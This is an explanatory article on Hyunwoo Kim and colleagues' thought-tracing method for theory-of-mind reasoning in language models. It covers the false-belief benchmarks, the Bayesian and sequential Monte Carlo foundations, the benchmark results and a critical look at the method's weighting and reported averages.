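# Thought-tracing: Hyunwoo Kim's hypothesis-driven method for theory-of-mind reasoning in language models

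## What problem is thought-tracing meant to solve?

Thought-tracing is a method for getting a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to track what one person in a text believes and wants. The model writes several guesses about that person's state of mind, rates how well each one explains what the person does next, and carries the better guesses forward through the story. Kim, Sclar and colleagues published the method in February 2025 in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) that year. The method runs while the model is answering and requires no extra training.

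Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or knows. The usual test is a very short story. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. Alice puts some celery in a basket while Bob is in the room, then leaves. While she is away, Bob moves the celery to a box. The test question is where Alice will look for it when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she left the celery there and has no reason to think it has moved.

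That is a false-belief question, one about a person whose belief no longer matches the facts, usually because they missed a change. If Alice had stayed and watched Bob, the right answer would be the box, and the same question would be a true-belief question, one about a person whose belief is correct. A fair test needs both kinds, because a program could get every true-belief question right by always naming the celery's current location, or every false-belief question right by always naming its first location, without considering Alice at all. Questions can also be about what one person thinks another believes, such as where Bob thinks Alice will look. When Sclar and colleagues asked ChatGPT that question in May 2023, it picked the box, reasoning that Bob would assume Alice expected the celery to be there.

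### Kim's earlier work

According to Computation & Cognition Lab's *Hyunwoo Kim*, Kim studied psychology and computer science before his doctorate at Seoul National University, was a postdoctoral researcher at NVIDIA in 2025, and was due to move to the Korean university KAIST in 2026. His first papers on theory of mind in language models measured how the models fail at it. In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) tested thirteen models on conversations that people leave and rejoin. The models often answered one question about who knew something correctly but missed another that depended on the same fact. Kim and colleagues call such successes "illusory" theory of mind.

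Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, then tested which step of the reasoning fails. They split the celery problem into two steps. Perception inference is working out who saw or heard what (did Alice see Bob move the celery?). Perception-to-belief inference is working out what someone believes from what they perceived (if Alice did not see the move, where does she think the celery is?). They gave eight models, including GPT-4o, stories and conversations and asked which people perceived each sentence. Average accuracy was 78% on the stories and 93% on the conversations, and in the conversations it hardly differed between false-belief and true-belief cases. Next, they gave the models the correct list of who perceived what and asked the belief questions. The models still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, and in most settings the list barely helped them.

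So the models mostly identified that Alice was out of the room but failed to use that information. Jung and colleagues attribute part of this failure to weak inhibitory control, meaning that a model does not suppress information that it has read but the character lacks. In their method, PercepToM, the model lists who perceived each sentence, a simple string-matching program deletes everything the character missed, and the model answers from what remains. Once the sentence about Bob is deleted, Alice's belief matches the remaining story. PercepToM raised scores, especially on false-belief questions.

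Deletion only works from what a person perceived to what they believe, though. It can't be used to infer what someone wants from the cupboards they open. That requires reasoning from actions back to thoughts, which some of the team behind thought-tracing had already worked on. Kim's co-authors were Melanie Sclar, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying, Sydney Levine, Yang Liu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Yejin Choi. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, had helped develop the best-known mathematical account of how people reason this way.

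### Thoughts have no answer key

Kim and colleagues start by contrasting theory of mind with mathematics and programming, where a program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests. Much of the recent progress in machine reasoning depends on such checks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem and is rewarded for the correct ones. Checks can also help while the model is answering, by picking the best of several attempts or dropping a half-finished one that has already gone wrong. These methods do not carry over directly to inferring other people's thoughts. If a character closes a cupboard and sighs, no program can confirm what she was hoping to find.

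Test questions about beliefs have official answers, because whoever wrote the story decided who saw what. If the story is simple enough, a program can even derive the beliefs by rule. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues use a simulator based on dynamic epistemic logic, a formal account of how knowledge changes as events happen, to generate training data for a verifier that scores each belief update in a model's reasoning. This kind of checking works for stories simple enough to simulate, but Kim and colleagues wanted a method for open-ended text, for which nobody has a simulator.

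Even in simple stories, the official answer can be less certain than it looks. Sclar and colleagues describe a story in which Oliver and Ethan are in a front yard with an object in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. The official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. In a small study, 80% of people agreed when the object was a hat and the new container was a box. When they were an apple and a pantry, only 20% agreed, because a pantry is normally in the kitchen, where Ethan now is. Sclar and colleagues fixed such stories by adding sentences that state where each container is, but this can't be done with a novel or a real conversation.

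### Bayesian theory of mind

People routinely infer what others are thinking without being given the correct answers. On one account, they ask which beliefs and desires would make the observed behaviour sensible. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, turned this account into a working model, Bayesian theory of mind, and illustrated it with a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks sometimes come to campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spots. From the office door, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

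Most people who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck would be behind the building. That is quite a feat, given that the Mexican truck never appears. The model reaches the same conclusion with Bayes' rule, which for a single action reads:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, P what the person perceives in it, D the person's desires and A the action. B covers two beliefs, B₀ before the person looks and B₁ after. The left side is the probability that an observer wants to know, that of a combination of beliefs, desires, perceptions and circumstances given the action. The right side, read from right to left, starts with how plausible the initial beliefs, desires and situation were before the action was observed. It multiplies that by the chance that someone in this situation would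 perceive P, then by the chance that perceiving P would turn belief B₀ into B₁, and finally by the chance that a person with belief B₁ and desires D would do A. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer works out this product for every candidate combination and rescales the results to add up to one.

Invented numbers for the celery story illustrate this. Suppose that, based on what Alice could perceive, a reader is 80% sure she believes the celery is in the basket, allowing some chance that she glimpsed Bob through the door. Alice comes back and walks to the basket. Suppose someone who believes the celery is in the basket would do that nine times in ten, and someone who believes it is in the box would do it one time in ten. Multiplying the probability of each belief by the probability of her action gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the basket and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the box. After rescaling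 these to sum to 1, the reader should be about 97% sure that Alice believes the celery is in the basket.

The model predicts human judgements well. Across 73 food-truck scenarios, its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A simplified version that assumed the student always knew where every truck was could not predict the belief ratings at all. The belief ratings alone are weaker evidence for the model, because a crude rule based on the direction of movement matched them almost as well (0.77), though it reached only 0.62 on desires.

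The probabilities are hard to obtain. Baker and colleagues needed a map with walls and a line-of-sight calculation to determine what the student perceives. They listed every possible arrangement of trucks in parking spots to cover what he might believe. They represented his desires as a number for each truck, set against a small penalty for each step he took, and a planning program worked out which moves would best serve those desires under each belief. None of this transfers to a story about an office party, which would need a new world, a new list of beliefs and a new planner. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *AutoToM*, where they say that the handcrafted agent models in earlier systems of this type are robust but fail to generalize across domains.

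*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already used a language model to estimate how likely an action is under a given belief and goal. But its system required training that model on data about household activity and converting each scene into symbols, and it compared only the two hypotheses supplied by the question. Kim and colleagues' thought-tracing instead uses an off-the-shelf language model to replace the map, the list of beliefs and the planner, and the model traces without access to the question.

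### Sequential Monte Carlo

Replacing the hand-built parts with a language model creates a new problem, because nobody can list every thought that an English sentence might express. Baker and colleagues had few enough possibilities to go through them all; their second experiment had 24 possible worlds.

Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of statistical methods for tracking something hidden that changes over time and has too many possible states to enumerate. It keeps a limited set of weighted guesses, called particles. When a new observation arrives, the method updates each guess to the present and reweights it by how probable the observation would be if the guess were true. Occasionally it draws a new set from the existing guesses in proportion to their weights, which duplicates good guesses and drops poor ones.

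In an example from Jin and colleagues, Emily walks into a kitchen, passes a wine glass on a table without picking it up, and starts looking in cabinets. The guess that she wants a wine glass explains this badly, so it would lose weight. The guess that she wants a cupcake, which she has not seen yet, explains it well enough and would gain weight. If she later opened the microwave, took out a cupcake and left, the cupcake guess would be close to certain. A method that had settled on only the wine glass when she walked in would have no other guess to consider. One limitation is that a small set of guesses may never contain the right one, and reweighting cannot add it.

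In thought-tracing, each particle is a plain-English hypothesis about the person's mental state. The language model writes the hypotheses and judges how likely the person's action is under each. Kim and colleagues describe the method as inspired by sequential Monte Carlo because they leave out part of the exact weight calculation.

### The four benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested the method on four existing sets of questions. Members of the team had helped create all of them except BigToM.

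**ParaphrasedToMi** consists of stories like the one about the celery. It is based on ToMi, which Le, Boureau and Nickel introduced in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019) after finding that programs could solve earlier tests by exploiting regularities in the data. Sclar and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 reword ToMi's stock sentences to make the actions harder to spot, and Kim and colleagues used 600 of the resulting questions.

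*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced **BigToM**, a set of 5,000 items that GPT-4 wrote from a fixed causal template. In one item, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model must predict what Noor believes or will do, or infer her belief from what she does. Kim and colleagues found that many items had incoherent stories or debatable answers, so they had 510 people re-answer 600 items and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed.

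**MMToM-QA** has 600 two-choice questions about the beliefs and goals of someone searching a home, as in Emily's case. One option is much more likely than the other given what the person has done, but neither is certain. The original benchmark pairs video with text, but Kim and colleagues used 200 text-only questions. They also replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, because some objects turned up in implausible places.

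FANToM consists of conversations among several people. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is gone Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The questions that follow address this gap in Kailey's knowledge in different ways: What breed would Kailey think the dog is? Who knows the breed? Does David know it?

FANToM's strictest measure, the all-questions score, gives credit for a conversation only if the model answers every belief question about it correctly. A model that had an independent 80% chance of getting each of five questions right would get all five right only about a third of the time. The measure is deliberately strict because a model that answers that Kailey does not know the breed, then lists her among those who do, has not really followed the conversation. In a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, graduate students scored 87.5% on a version without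 the free-text questions, while GPT-4 scored at best 26.6% with chain-of-thought prompting (instructions to reason step by step before answering).

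## How does the algorithm work?

Thought-tracing takes a text and the name of one person in it, whom Kim and colleagues call the target agent. It outputs the same text broken into steps, with notes at each step on what the person perceived and was probably thinking. A model then reads these notes along with the original text to answer a question about the story.

The method traces a person's thoughts without using the question. It can therefore run on text for which nobody has written any questions, and the model can't shape its guesses to fit the answer options. The drawback is that the model has to guess what will matter. If the question is whether someone wants a cupcake or a wine glass, the notes may mention neither. The method still needs the name of a person to follow, and on a benchmark the obvious choice is the person the question is about, so the name may give the model a small hint.

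### From sentences to steps

The algorithm first labels every sentence as an action or a state. An action is anything the target agent does or says, and everything else is a state, including descriptions of the surroundings, other people's behaviour and the target's own characteristics. When the method traces Alice in the celery story, her leaving the room is an action, while Bob moving the celery is a state, because for Alice it is something that happens in the world.

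Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the sentences of ParaphrasedToMi and BigToM, apparently even when they were testing a different model, so GPT-4o's labels may have helped other models a little on those two benchmarks. They labeled FANToM and MMToM-QA with fixed rules, which are presumably enough because FANToM's transcripts show who is speaking and each MMToM-QA text follows a single person.

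The next step is perception inference. For each state, the model writes down whether the target perceived it, and for each action, what the target perceived while doing it. The notes on Alice should record that she did not see Bob move the celery. PercepToM, the earlier method from Jung and colleagues, would then delete the sentence about Bob. Thought-tracing keeps it and relies on the model to take the note into account. Keeping the sentence preserves the whole story for reasoning about goals, but that sentence tends to mislead models about Alice.

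Kim and colleagues call the result a trajectory, a numbered series of steps. Each step t has a state sₜ, an action aₜ (which can be empty) and a perception note pₜ.

### Writing and rating the hypotheses

At the first step, the model reads s₁, a₁ and p₁ and writes a list of four hypotheses about what the target is thinking. Each starts with a weight of 1/4. Writing them as one list matters because Kim and colleagues use greedy decoding throughout, which always picks the most probable next piece of text. Four separate requests with the same prompt would produce the same hypothesis four times.

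At each later step, the model rewrites every hypothesis in light of what has happened since. This is propagation, and Kim and colleagues write it as:

hₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ ~ Pr(hₜ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾, (s, a, p)₁…ₜ)   (equation 1)

Here hₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is hypothesis i at step t, ~ means "drawn from", and (s, a, p)₁…ₜ stands for all the states, actions and perception notes from step 1 through step t. The probability comes from the language model. The model takes one old hypothesis and the story so far and writes a new hypothesis that follows from them.

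If the step contains an action, the model then rates how well each new hypothesis explains it:

wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = Pr(aₜ | hₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, (s, a, p)₁…ₜ₋₁, sₜ, pₜ)   (equation 2)

The weight wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true, given the earlier steps and the current state and perception note. It can be estimated from the probabilities a language model assigns to text, but Kim and colleagues found that a cruder approach gave better and more stable results. They ask the model to choose one of six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", then convert the choice to a number and rescale the four numbers to add up to one.

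The six-point scale limits how much one action can shift the relative weights of the hypotheses. If the lowest option counts as about 0.1, an action can favour one hypothesis over another by at most about nine to one, even if it would make no sense under the second. This protects a good hypothesis from a single bad rating, but it also means implausible ones take longer to eliminate.

### David and the stove

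Kim and colleagues print part of a trace from MMToM-QA in which a man named David searches the cabinets in Room C. He opens the third cabinet, finds it empty and closes it. Then he opens the stove, which contains an Object H and a piece of Object J, and closes that too. The printed trace includes only the final notes, so the four hypotheses and their scores below are invented to show how the calculation would go when David opens the stove.

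| Hypothesis | Likelihood of opening the stove | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| He wants Object E and thinks it may be in the stove | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| He wants Object E and thinks it is in Room A | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| He wants something he saw earlier in Room B | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| He has given up looking | 0.1 | 0.083 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.2, and dividing each by 1.2 gives the weights. One hypothesis now has a weight of 0.75, and the other three have about 0.083 each. If this continued, the model would use most of its computation to update hypotheses that have little effect on the result. Statisticians call this degeneracy and measure it by the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4, and a single hypothesis with all the weight gives 1. David's weights give 1 / (0.75² + 3 × 0.083²), or about 1.7.

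Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 2, so the algorithm resamples. It draws a new set of four hypotheses from the current ones, in proportion to their weights. On average, the stove hypothesis fills three of the four places, and each of the others has about a 71% chance of not being drawn.

Suppose instead that the competing hypotheses had scored higher, so that the four likelihoods were 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights would be 0.5, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.06, and the effective sample size about 2.8, so the algorithm would keep all four hypotheses. Two strong hypotheses and two weak ones (0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1) would also stay above the threshold, at about 2.4. With only four hypotheses, a threshold of 2 means that resampling happens when one hypothesis has a much larger weight than the others.

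Resampling creates duplicates, which the next step, rejuvenation, is meant to deal with. The algorithm measures how similar the hypotheses are by Jaccard similarity, usually the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. If the similarity is above 0.25, the model paraphrases the hypotheses. This threshold is low, since two hypotheses that each contain twenty different words reach it when they share eight. "David wants Object E" and "David wants Object H" score 0.6, although they make competing claims about what David wants. Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two hypotheses express the same thought, and the algorithm probably paraphrases many sets that were already varied enough. That should do little harm, since a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning.

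### The finished trace

After going through the whole story, the model returns to each step and summarizes the four hypotheses there, taking their weights into account. Numerical guesses could be summarized by an average and a spread, but English sentences can't, so Kim and colleagues ask the model for what they describe as a weighted consensus. They then put each summary after the sentence and perception note it belongs to, using tags to label each part.

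For the stove, the printed summary begins, "David believed that there might be an Object E in the stove." It attributes this belief to his systematic search of the storage spaces and adds that he saw he was wrong when he looked inside. The entry for the cabinet follows the same pattern. Neither entry mentions another object that David might want or gives the model's confidence. If one of the four hypotheses had been about a different object, a model answering questions from this trace would not have that information. The summary can therefore lose much of the uncertainty that the method was tracking.

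The method also requires many model requests. Each step with an action needs a perception note, four rewritten hypotheses, four ratings and a summary. If each takes its own request, the step uses ten, not counting any paraphrasing. Following a second character requires repeating the whole process.

### How it differs from sequential Monte Carlo

The full importance weight in sequential Monte Carlo, which Kim and colleagues do not compute, is:

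new weight ∝ old weight × Pr(aₜ | hₜ) × Pr(hₜ | hₜ₋₁) / q(hₜ)

The first factor is how well the hypothesis has done so far. The second is the probability of the new action, given by equation 2. The last part is a correction that divides the probability that the person's thoughts would change from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ by q(hₜ), the probability that the language model would write hₜ at this point. Without it, a thought would count for too much if the model tended to write it often.

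Equation 2, as printed, contains only the probability of the action. How this affects the results depends on details of the equations and settings. The points below are interpretations of the published versions, which may differ from the code used in the experiments.

The algorithm uses the same action twice. Equation 1 includes the current action, so the model already has David's opening of the stove in its input when it rewrites the hypotheses. The algorithm then weights each hypothesis by how likely that same action is under it. Suppose two thoughts were equally likely beforehand, and the action has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the first should end up at 75%. A model that takes the action into account perfectly would already write the first thought 75% of the time, so weighting by 0.9 and 0.3 afterward raises it to 90%, which is too confident.

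The opposite error can also occur, because a model with information about the stove can adjust every hypothesis to fit David's action. "He thinks it is in Room A" becomes "he thinks it is in Room A but is checking the stove first". All four hypotheses then get high ratings and their weights stay close to 1/4, so the weighting barely distinguishes them. The perception note makes this worse. For the stove, it records what David saw as he opened and closed it, and equation 2 includes that note among the things already known. Taken literally, the equation requires the model to estimate how likely David was to open the stove given that he opened it, and the answer is the same under every hypothesis.

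Showing the model the latest action is still useful because the method uses only four hypotheses. If the model wrote them without seeing the action, it could easily miss the right one. A model that sees the action can write a new thought to explain it. Standard sequential Monte Carlo also allows this kind of informed guessing, but it relies on the correction to keep the weights accurate.

Equation 2 also does not include the old weight. *MindZero* (2026), a later method for inferring users' beliefs and goals as they act, uses the usual rule of multiplying the prior probability of a mental state by the likelihood of all the actions so far. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes how to do this one action at a time. Each combination of a goal and a starting situation begins with its prior probability as its weight, which is then multiplied by the likelihood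 of each new action.

The difference can be large. For example, one hypothesis might give three successive actions likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, while another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. If both start with equal weights, multiplying the likelihoods gives the first hypothesis about 99% of the weight. Equation 2 as printed uses only the third likelihood, so the two hypotheses get equal weight. A person's most recent action would then dominate the summary for that step, even if it was uninformative.

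Resampling can make up for this, because immediately afterward a successful hypothesis has more copies instead of more weight, so its record survives. The slides in Stanford University's *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) describe a version for text generation that resamples at every step. Each weight there only has to measure whether the latest addition made a draft more or less promising, because the earlier draft has already been through a selection. Thought-tracing resamples only when the effective sample size falls below 2, and dropping the old weights makes that rarer. For example, suppose the likelihoods under four hypotheses are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for two actions in a row. If the weights accumulated, the effective sample size would fall to about 1.9, low enough to resample, but under equation 2 it stays at 2.8 both times.

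The reading that new weights replace the old ones is the one the code is most likely to contradict. Kim and colleagues call the step a "weight update", and their pseudocode gives it the existing weights along with the hypotheses, so a program could well multiply the old weights by the new ones. Even if it does not, the wording of the hypotheses still reflects some of the history, because the model rewrites each hypothesis using the previous one and the whole story so far.

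The last difference comes from greedy decoding. In ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, copies of a good guess soon drift apart, because each one moves on with some randomness. That is how the method explores variations on its best idea. Under greedy decoding, identical hypotheses with identical prompts get identical continuations. Paraphrasing changes the prompt, so the copies may separate, but only if the model responds to differences of wording between sentences that mean the same thing. Two identical hypotheses paraphrased separately would even get the same paraphrase, so the model would have to rewrite them together to produce any variety. After one or two resamplings, the four hypotheses could easily be one thought in four versions. In return, the results are easier to reproduce, since the main source of chance left is the draw at each resampling.

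A weight of 0.75 in thought-tracing is therefore better read as the model's rating of how well one explanation fits the latest action compared with three others, not as a 75% probability.

### Why Kim and colleagues simplified it

Kim and colleagues do not use full importance weights because these require the language model's log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the text), which most companies that sell access to models do not provide. Having the log probabilities would not completely solve the problem, because they apply to an exact string of words. The same thought can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of the probability of the thought behind it.

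Without that requirement, the method can run on any model that follows written instructions, including closed models such as GPT-4o. It also avoids the compute-heavy planning that *MindZero* identifies as an obstacle to using exact Bayesian inference outside the laboratory. The same procedure can handle both a search of a kitchen and a conversation about a dog.

In a small, fully specified world, a Bayesian model with the right assumptions computes the right probabilities, and sequential Monte Carlo gets closer to them as more particles are added. Thought-tracing has no such guarantee, and more hypotheses would not remove the errors described above. Kim and colleagues say that explicit Bayesian models are still more reliable in closed worlds.

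## Does it improve answers, and which parts matter?

Kim and colleagues tested thought-tracing on four general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model answered the benchmark questions in four ways: directly, with chain-of-thought, with the finished trace, and with both the trace and chain-of-thought. The table gives the percentage correct on three of the benchmarks. The FANToM figures are all-questions scores from a sample of 64 conversations with 1,086 questions.

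| Benchmark | Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Thought-tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaphrasedToMi | GPT-4o | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 61.5 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 57.3 | 67.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| FANToM | GPT-4o | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 17.0 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
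| | Qwen 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 32.1 |
| MMToM-QA | GPT-4o | 56.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 53.0 |

The clearest gains are on ParaphrasedToMi. Thought-tracing raised scores by 14 to 19.5 points over direct answering and beat chain-of-thought by at least 6.5 points for every model. With a few hundred questions, chance could explain a gap of two or three points, but not gaps this large.

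Most of the improvement came from false-belief questions. GPT-4o's score on those rose from 38.5 to 84.5, while its score on true-belief questions fell from 80.5 to 67.5. The trace made GPT-4o less likely to assume that every character knows where an object is, but somewhat too ready to assume that a character has missed something. Llama and Qwen improved by ten points or more on both kinds of question, which is better evidence that the trace helps a model track what a character believes.

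On FANToM, the trace alone helped much less. Only Gemini clearly beat its own chain-of-thought score. GPT-4o probably solved the same number of conversations with either method, since its scores of 40.7% with chain-of-thought and 41.5% with the trace fit 22 out of 54 and 22 out of 53. Adding chain-of-thought to the trace gave every model its best FANToM score. Qwen went from about one solved conversation with either method alone to about 17 with both. The trace apparently contained useful information that Qwen could not apply consistently without writing out its reasoning.

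### Exceptions to the claim

Kim and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that thought-tracing improves every model on every benchmark. With the trace alone, Llama's score on MMToM-QA fell from 47.0 to 44.0, a difference of only six questions out of 200.

The BigToM results are weak evidence for or against the method. The models scored between 94.0 and 98.0 when they answered directly, which left almost no room for improvement, and Gemini scored 98.0 both with and without the trace. Dropping the items that people disagreed about was bound to leave fairly easy questions, and it probably also removed many of those that best suit the method. Average agreement was 94% on questions about what someone who missed a change now believes, but only 68% to 79% on questions about the belief behind an action.

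A bigger problem is that some of the preprint's MMToM-QA averages do not match their component scores. The percentages are consistent with 102 belief questions and 98 goal questions. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought scored 82.3 on beliefs and 56.1 on goals, which would make the average about 69.5, but the preprint gives 56.0, lower than either score. If 69.5 is right, chain-of-thought alone did as well as the combination of both methods (69.0), and thought-tracing gave GPT-4o no gain on this benchmark. If the average is right and the goal score is wrong, the goal score should be about 28.6.

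In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later got 61.4 from GPT-4o with chain-of-thought, with 85.3 on beliefs and 43.5 on goals. Their run doesn't settle the question because they used the original object names.

Gemini's result with the trace alone has a similar discrepancy. Its scores on beliefs (75.5) and goals (21.4) imply an average of 49.0, not 54.0, which would be slightly worse than answering directly. The safest reading is that the trace alone did little on MMToM-QA. The combination beat direct answers by 11 to 14 points for all four models, and beat chain-of-thought by a wide margin for Llama, Gemini and Qwen.

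Splitting the questions by type is more revealing than the averages. Thought-tracing alone raised every model's score on beliefs and lowered every model's score on goals:

| Model | Beliefs, direct | Beliefs, traced | Goals, direct | Goals, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 78.4 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.0 | 59.8 | 42.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
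| Qwen 2.5 | 51.0 | 60.8 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50. Even with chain-of-thought added to the trace, no model scored above 46.9 on questions about goals. This is disappointing for a method that reasons backward from actions, because inferring goals from actions is a task that could never be handled by just deleting the sentences about events a character didn't see.

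### The ignored-object error

A model that scores well below 50 on two-option questions is making the same mistake repeatedly. Kim and colleagues read through thought-tracing's errors on MMToM-QA and found a likely candidate for that mistake. When a person keeps coming across an object and leaves it alone, the models often guess that the person is looking for it. They should conclude the opposite, since someone who wanted the object would have picked it up.

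In an example from Yi and colleagues, Karen opens and closes the fridge, then opens the microwave, which contains a bag of chips, and closes that too. The model has to decide whether she is more likely to be looking for the chips or a remote control. Suppose that someone who wanted chips would leave them there 10% of the time, and someone who wanted a remote control would leave them 95% of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants the chips falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95), or about 10%. GPT-4o wrote that leaving the chips "suggests she might be looking for something else", but still chose the chips, on the grounds that she had not touched anything related to a remote control.

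The weighting step in thought-tracing should catch this error, but only if at least one of the four hypotheses names something else Karen might want and the model gives "she closes the microwave" a low rating under the chips hypothesis.

Kim and colleagues suspected that perception inference was the cause, because it fills the trace with notes about the objects a person has seen. Removing it lowered the average on MMToM-QA by 7.0 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Gemini, and made no difference for Llama. GPT-4o also made the mistake about Karen without thought-tracing, so the bias probably comes from the models the method runs on.

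### What happens without each step

Kim and colleagues removed perception inference and the weighting in separate experiments, using three of the models. To remove the weighting, they gave all four hypotheses equal weight at every step. That also switches off resampling, which equal weights never trigger. On ParaphrasedToMi, the reported drops work out to these scores:

| Model | Direct answer | Full thought-tracing | Without perception inference | Without weighting |
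|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 76.0 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 74.3 | 54.8 | 70.0 |

Without perception inference, GPT-4o loses 16.2 of the 16.5 points it gains from thought-tracing, and Gemini loses all 19.5. The hypotheses seem to help very little on these stories unless the model first writes down what the person could see.

The same pattern partly holds on FANToM. GPT-4o's score fell by 17.0 points and Gemini's by 20.8, but both stayed above their direct scores, while Llama's fell back to zero.

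The weighting matters less. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi and 4.0 on MMToM-QA, and made no difference on FANToM. Across all three models, scores fell in eight of nine comparisons and stayed the same in the other, so the weighting probably helps a little. The largest drop was 9.0 points, for Gemini on MMToM-QA. But this is one of the scores with the faulty average, and if Gemini started from 49.0, the loss could be closer to 4.

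These tests don't include a trace with the perception notes but no hypotheses, so we can't tell whether the hypotheses add anything beyond the notes. There is some reason to think they do, because Jung and colleagues had found that giving models a correct list of who perceived what barely helped in most settings. Writing down what Alice probably thinks may get a model to use the fact that she was out of the room. But a single hypothesis might be enough for that, and Kim and colleagues used four throughout. They also removed steps only from thought-tracing without chain-of-thought, so it isn't clear which steps matter when the two are combined, the setup that did best on FANToM and MMToM-QA.

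Kim and colleagues also tried having the model correct its previous hypothesis before writing the next one. This lowered scores in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 9.0 points, and raised the other by 0.2. They suggest that mistaken corrections may accumulate from step to step. Self-correction has worked in some other domains, but here the model has no way to test whether a correction is right.

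### A rerun on newer models

For *MindZero*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Peking University ran the original thought-tracing code, with its prompts unchanged, on all 600 MMToM-QA questions. They also ran AutoToM, Zhang and colleagues' method, in which a language model builds an explicit Bayesian model of the person for each problem.

| Model | Direct answer | Thought-tracing | AutoToM |
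|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.8 | 43.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 44.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.8 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 72.3 | 80.2 |

This is probably the best evidence that thought-tracing works on MMToM-QA, since it comes from a different team, uses three times as many questions and shows a gain for all six models. The stronger models gained a modest 3.0 to 5.3 points. Both small Llama models stayed below 50, so for them the method mostly reduced a bias toward the wrong answer. AutoToM did better with every model, though by only 0.2 points with Qwen3 4B.

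The ranking changed on a different task, set in a grid world. A person sets out to put two of eight objects next to each other, and the model must predict which object they will pick up or where they will take it. Thought-tracing matched or beat AutoToM with all five models. It also beat direct answers with four of the five, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the inputs differed. Thought-tracing can't process images, so the researchers gave it exact coordinates and a text map, while the models answering directly had to read a picture.

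Thought-tracing also used far more computation than answering directly. *MindZero* estimates computation by multiplying a model's active parameters by the tokens (pieces of text) it processes. For Llama 3.1 8B, its figures work out to about 36,000 tokens per question with thought-tracing and 800 for a direct answer. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' description of their traces as short, because they counted only the text the model wrote and compared it with the output of reasoning models. Most of the computation probably comes from rereading the story at each request.

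Some of the gain might therefore come from extra computation in general. Qwen3 235B's results suggest otherwise, since it scored 59.8 with thought-tracing and only 54.0 in its own long-reasoning mode, which used somewhat more computation. But GPT-5.2 scored higher in its reasoning mode (73.5) than with thought-tracing (68.0).

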